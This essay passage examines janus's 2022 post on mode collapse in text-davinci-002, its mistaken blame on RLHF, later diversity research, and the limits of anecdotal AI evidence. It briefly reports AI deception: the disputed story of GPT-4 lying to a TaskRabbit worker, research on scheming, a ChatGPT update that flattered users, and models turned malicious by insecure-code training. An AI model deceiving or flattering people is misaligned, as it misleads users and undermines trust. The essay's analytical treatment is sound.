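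Some people told janus that the model was just behaving as if someone had turned the temperature down. If so, turning it up should have restored the variety, but at 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon became nonsense. Software applies a temperature *T* by raising each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to total 100%. In an invented example, a model gives the most likely token 99.45%, five sensible alternatives 0.1% each, and 50,000 senseless tokens 0.05% between them. At a temperature of 1.9, the most likely token drops to 24%, but the sensible alternatives together reach only 3%, and the senseless tokens get 73%.

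Finally, janus changed words partway through a reply and let the model continue. One inserted sentence described people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model briefly went along with this, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, saying it was up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. Janus called such endings attractors and had found none like them in the base model. Anthropic used the same word in 2025 for the blissful conversations, but it is a standard term in mathematics, so the shared word is little evidence of where Anthropic got it.

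### The wrong cause

Conjecture's copy of the post is dated 8 November 2022. Eleven days later, janus announced the mistake about RLHF, shortened the title, put a correction at the top, and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever janus had blamed RLHF.

OpenAI's documentation soon identified the method as FeedME, short for "feedback made easy". It is a kind of supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of good examples. People wrote some of the examples, and others were answers from earlier models that raters had given full marks. In RLHF, by contrast, the model keeps producing new answers during training and learns from their scores. Jan Leike of OpenAI said few if any of the top-rated examples came from base models. Some may therefore have come from a model trained with RLHF, and text-davinci-002 could have picked up that model's tendencies.

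For months, janus had told dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. Janus could not remember how the assumption had become so firm. The post thanks people at Anthropic and OpenAI for discussions, and janus thought that silence from people who seemed knowledgeable might have been mistaken for confirmation. Some of them may not have known, and others may not have been free to say. Janus apologised for contributing to a "misinformation cascade".

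OpenAI's publications made it easy to believe that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF. Its paper described using RLHF to make the InstructGPT models, and its documentation called text-davinci-002 one of them. A side note in a blog post mentioned that the models on sale had been trained by a "similar but slightly different" method, but janus found it only while preparing the correction. Contact with professionals had made janus more confident in the mistaken claim, but publishing it led to a correction in less than two weeks.

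Before the correction, a LessWrong moderator had featured the post because its examples seemed to show what RLHF does to language models. Afterward, the moderator still found the post interesting but guessed that they would not have featured it without the mistake.

### How long the claim lasted

Early in 2023, Hubinger and colleagues called it "pretty well-understood" that models trained with reinforcement learning often suffer mode collapse, and cited a post by janus. Hubinger was one of the people janus had thanked. Another writer on LessWrong cited the same post as a reason to dislike RLHF. When a reader objected that the post was evidence about supervised fine-tuning, the writer replied that it also contained examples from RLHF.

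That was true, but janus had not found those examples. Paul Christiano had told janus about one, the model that wrote only about wedding parties. The other came from an OpenAI paper about a model that summarised Reddit posts. After too much training against predicted human ratings, it used one template for almost every summary, including the same misspellings. Both models were trained too much, so the examples show that RLHF can cause mode collapse, but not that it usually does.

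In March 2023, the Conjecture post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which, unlike text-davinci-002, OpenAI had trained with RLHF. It also compared both with their base model, code-davinci-002. janus could not have made these comparisons because OpenAI had not yet released text-davinci-003 when janus wrote.

The tester measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options:

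*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A fair choice among the 101 numbers from 0 to 100 has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If a model gives one number a 70% probability and splits the rest evenly among the others, the entropy is about 2.9 bits.

On janus's first random number prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97 as text-davinci-002 had. Across four prompts, two of them janus's own, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the other models. The story about the lawyer was weak evidence too. When the tester gave davinci its opening, somebody left in six of ten continuations. The tester used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive, but the result still suggests that the narrator's departure was partly just a likely continuation of the story.

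The tester thought RLHF might even protect variety, because developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point. A commenter was unconvinced and suggested that janus might be "right for the wrong reasons". Anyone who asked text-davinci-003 for a few poems could see that they were alike. The commenter also pointed out that the entropy of a single token can miss this similarity, since a model that ends every story at a wedding may still have many ways to word each sentence. The tester accepted that mode collapse was hard to measure, and had not meant to deny that it happens.

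### What researchers think now

Later experiments support janus's observation much better than janus's explanation. In a more careful version of the random number test, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) asked the base model Llama 3.1 and four post-trained versions of it for a number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 answers from each. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but its answers were spread much more evenly. Of the post-trained versions, the one with only supervised fine-tuning was the least skewed, which is the opposite of what Conjecture's tester had found with OpenAI's models.

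This predictability can hurt performance. West and Potts had the models play hide and seek against an opponent that could see their probabilities and always searched the most likely spot. The larger base model won 75.5% of the time, while the best post-trained version of the same size won 53.1%.

The makers of the open model Olmo 3 released a copy after every stage of training, which let Karouzos, Tan and Aletras track the loss of variety stage by stage in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They generated 16 answers to each prompt and used a second model to estimate how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without the separate scoring model that RLHF uses.

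| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training and ended up with about the same variety, but they lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues believe the cause is the supervised examples, which came from only two other models for Think and from a wider mix for Instruct. RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, kept nearly all its variety. This shows that reinforcement learning need not reduce variety much, but it doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause, because RL-Zero's rewards were not human ratings.

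Losing some of this variety is an improvement. On one set of programming tasks, 38% of the lost variety was among correct answers, and the rest was lost because the models stopped making a range of mistakes. A commenter on janus's post had made a similar point in 2022, that if a model assigns a claim an 80% probability, its developers want it to say "probably" every time, not "yes" four times out of five. The trade-off is less attractive for fiction. Think and Instruct wrote better stories than the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but 16 attempts contained the equivalent of about 2.6 different stories, compared with 6.9 from the base model.

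There is also a mathematical reason to expect collapse from RLHF. If training with the usual penalty works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is

*P*(answer) ∝ *P*₀(answer) × e^(*βr*)

Here *P*₀ is the probability before training, *r* is the answer's reward, and *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, training makes that answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other when *β* = 10, and about 148 times as likely when *β* = 50. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings the objective produces the collapse, whichever algorithm the developer uses. Conjecture's tester was therefore right that the penalty protects variety, but it does so only when it is strong enough.

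Other researchers propose different causes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to maximising average reward. *Verbalized Sampling* attributes it to raters' tendency to prefer familiar text, and its remedy is to ask the model for several possible answers with their probabilities. But Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't solve the problem on their own.

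In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, using supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO. All three methods made the models favour that side by default. More worryingly, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer matched it. Training them further only to recognise the matching answer restored much of the ability. A skilled prompter can often get around a model's default, but these results suggest that training can also weaken the abilities the prompter is trying to use.

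RLHF can reduce variety, as janus thought, but so can supervised fine-tuning, which is how text-davinci-002 was actually trained. Gwern's page *Generative AI mode collapse* now lists both as causes. The original claim could have done harm if a developer had switched to supervised fine-tuning to avoid mode collapse, but no developer is known to have done so.

### Whether explorers prompted the research

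Supporters of the explorers credit them with noticing odd behaviour early. They saw mode collapse, a loss of variety in a model's outputs, early but not first. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites four academic papers for this loss of variety, the oldest from 2021. But Janus's post vividly showed the problem in a model that many people were using. A later reviewer on LessWrong thought the post's biggest contribution was popularising the phrase "mode collapse" for language models. The phrase came from research on image generators.

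Some academics say they began with informal observations. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* calls the loss of variety a "well-known anecdotal observation" and sets out to measure it. By then many people had noticed that ChatGPT kept telling the same few jokes, so the anecdotes may not have come from explorers. West and Potts open their paper with the editors of a book of AI poetry, who thought newer models wrote worse poems.

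Being cited did not necessarily change anyone's research plans. Hubinger and colleagues thought safety researchers had no particular need to work on mode collapse, since AI companies would want to fix it anyway. They also thought mode collapse might be useful, because a model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes produce things no human would say.

The case is stronger for attention to a model's character, because Shanahan has said that his role-play approach draws heavily on janus. Bowman found nostalgebraist's essay useful, but that doesn't show that it changed his research. Companies also had other reasons to study character. Anthropic was already prompting a model to play a helpful assistant in 2021. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, which showed that character affects the product. An experiment also found that training on insecure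 code could make a model malicious in general, and this would have drawn attention to the subject even if no explorer had written about it.

The open-ended conversation tests are the part of Anthropic's system cards that most resembles what explorers do, and they have continued after the blissful conversations that made them famous stopped. Explorers had long argued for this kind of test. But the only such experiment that anyone at Anthropic has publicly traced to explorers' transcripts is Bowman's attempt to elicit prophecies, which mostly failed.

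It is even harder to show that explorers created professional interest in model welfare. Philosophers had been discussing machine consciousness for decades before the Google engineer Blake Lemoine made headlines in 2022 by claiming that LaMDA was sentient. The 2024 report "Taking AI Welfare Seriously", by a group of philosophers and AI researchers including Fish, urged companies to prepare for the possibility that some AI systems matter morally. Explorers probably had more effect on what Anthropic did for particular models, such as Claude 3 Opus, because they were among the people who would have missed that model.

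### The trouble with anecdotes

The harshest recent criticism of anecdotal evidence about AI was aimed at professional researchers, not explorers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, examined research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. It compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

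Those attempts seemed to succeed at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and researchers collected similar feats without asking how often they would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything that his chimpanzee, Nim, signed with his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs, in which he begged for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

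Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in work on scheming. Their best example is the story that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get him to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much else the researcher suggested. Summerfield and colleagues recommended that researchers report how often a behaviour occurs, include control conditions, define what they are testing, and be careful with words such as "pretend".

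Janus's post has fairly good controls, since it compares a post-trained model with a base model throughout. But it doesn't include a model with a different kind of post-training, which a claim about RLHF required.

Janus's post is less reliable on frequency. In the comments, one reader asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" and added up the probabilities. The model began the "no simple answer" reply about 36% of the time, and about half the time it just said that bugs are real. Asking it to answer clearly and concisely raised the share of straight answers above 95%. Another reader repeated the test and got the same result. From the post, that reader would have guessed about 90% for the evasive reply, two and a half times the measured rate. The behavior Janus described was real, though, and 36% is still a lot for such a silly answer.

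At least one of the infinite backrooms transcripts has the cueing problem too. The human's leading introduction gave cues roughly as Nim's trainers did, but less subtly.

The explorers' main reply is that researchers have to notice something before they can count it. Janus cut the hypotheses and proposed experiments from the mode collapse post, partly because there could be "benefits to sitting with nothing but Observations for a time". The review on LessWrong also defended this approach, because researchers had published few studies in which they observed the open-ended behaviour of language models and based their questions on what they saw. That is a good argument for exploring first, but a weaker defence of this post, because its title included a cause.

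Summerfield and colleagues partly agree. They think anecdotes are useful for illustrating what a model can do, and that researchers sometimes have good reason to publish early because models change so quickly. But they want a count to go with the anecdote. In janus's case, working out the 36% would have taken only a few minutes, because OpenAI's API displayed the probabilities and janus printed many of them.

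Janus's post was also more scientific than the TaskRabbit story in that it was easy to check. The prompt and the model were public, and readers corrected the impression in the comments. Nobody could do that with the TaskRabbit story, which came from professionals and appeared in a system card.

Explorers also supplied one of the critics' arguments. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that a language model can pretend in the way a person can, because it has no single identity and plays whatever role the prompt suggests. They cite a *Nature* paper by Shanahan and colleagues, who took much of this idea from janus's simulator theory. The theory can make people more excited about strange transcripts, but here it gave sceptics a reason to take them less literally.

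### Few models, long essays and famous names

Janus's mistake about RLHF came partly from studying one post-trained model very closely. Conjecture's tester warned that generalising from a single model "risks overstating conclusions", and Olmo 3 shows that the warning was right, since even two versions with the same base model lost their variety at different stages. Explorers' later devotion to Claude 3 Opus carries the same risk. But some things only become visible after hundreds of hours with one model, and academics specialise too. West and Potts used a single base model in two sizes, and thebes began with one model and two concepts. Other academics can repeat these experiments on another model by changing a few lines of code, but they can't reproduce an explorer's long familiarity with a model that way.

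Conjecture lost time to framings, and its founders regretted the months that went into *Simulators*. The mode collapse post seems to have been a better use of time. Its experiments were simple, other people could extend them, and one extension showed where the post was wrong. There is no comparable evidence that a large company gave up months of work for an explorer's theory.

The record gives only weak support to the idea that companies win explorers' loyalty by giving them access to models, though someone who depends on a company for models has a reason not to annoy it. Janus and antra publicly criticised Anthropic's retirement policy while relying on its models. Janus did keep to OpenAI's terms by withholding the GPT-4 base model's outputs, which made the notes harder to check but didn't make OpenAI look better.

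Affection for the models is probably a bigger source of bias. Someone who badly wants a company to keep a model available has a reason to describe it as irreplaceable. Summerfield and colleagues describe a similar problem among professionals, in that many researchers who study scheming already worry about powerful AI, belong to the same small community, and may be too quick to see what they fear.

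Credit is unevenly spread, more because of how readers remember sources than because of anything janus did. Janus's post credits Ian McKenzie with some of the random number experiments, Riley Goodside with an example about the shapes of letters, and Christiano with the wedding parties. Five months earlier, Megan Kinniment had posted that text-davinci-002, when asked for Morse code, kept drifting towards "I caught the fish". People rarely mention her example, though it is a very clear case of an attractor. Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory* includes Kinniment's post without her name and lists the wedding parties under janus.

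Academics have the opposite habit. When Karouzos and colleagues review earlier research on lost variety, they cite academic papers and no forum posts. Someone who read only their review would not learn that janus had written about the subject, although people who know it only from LessWrong could easily think janus discovered it.
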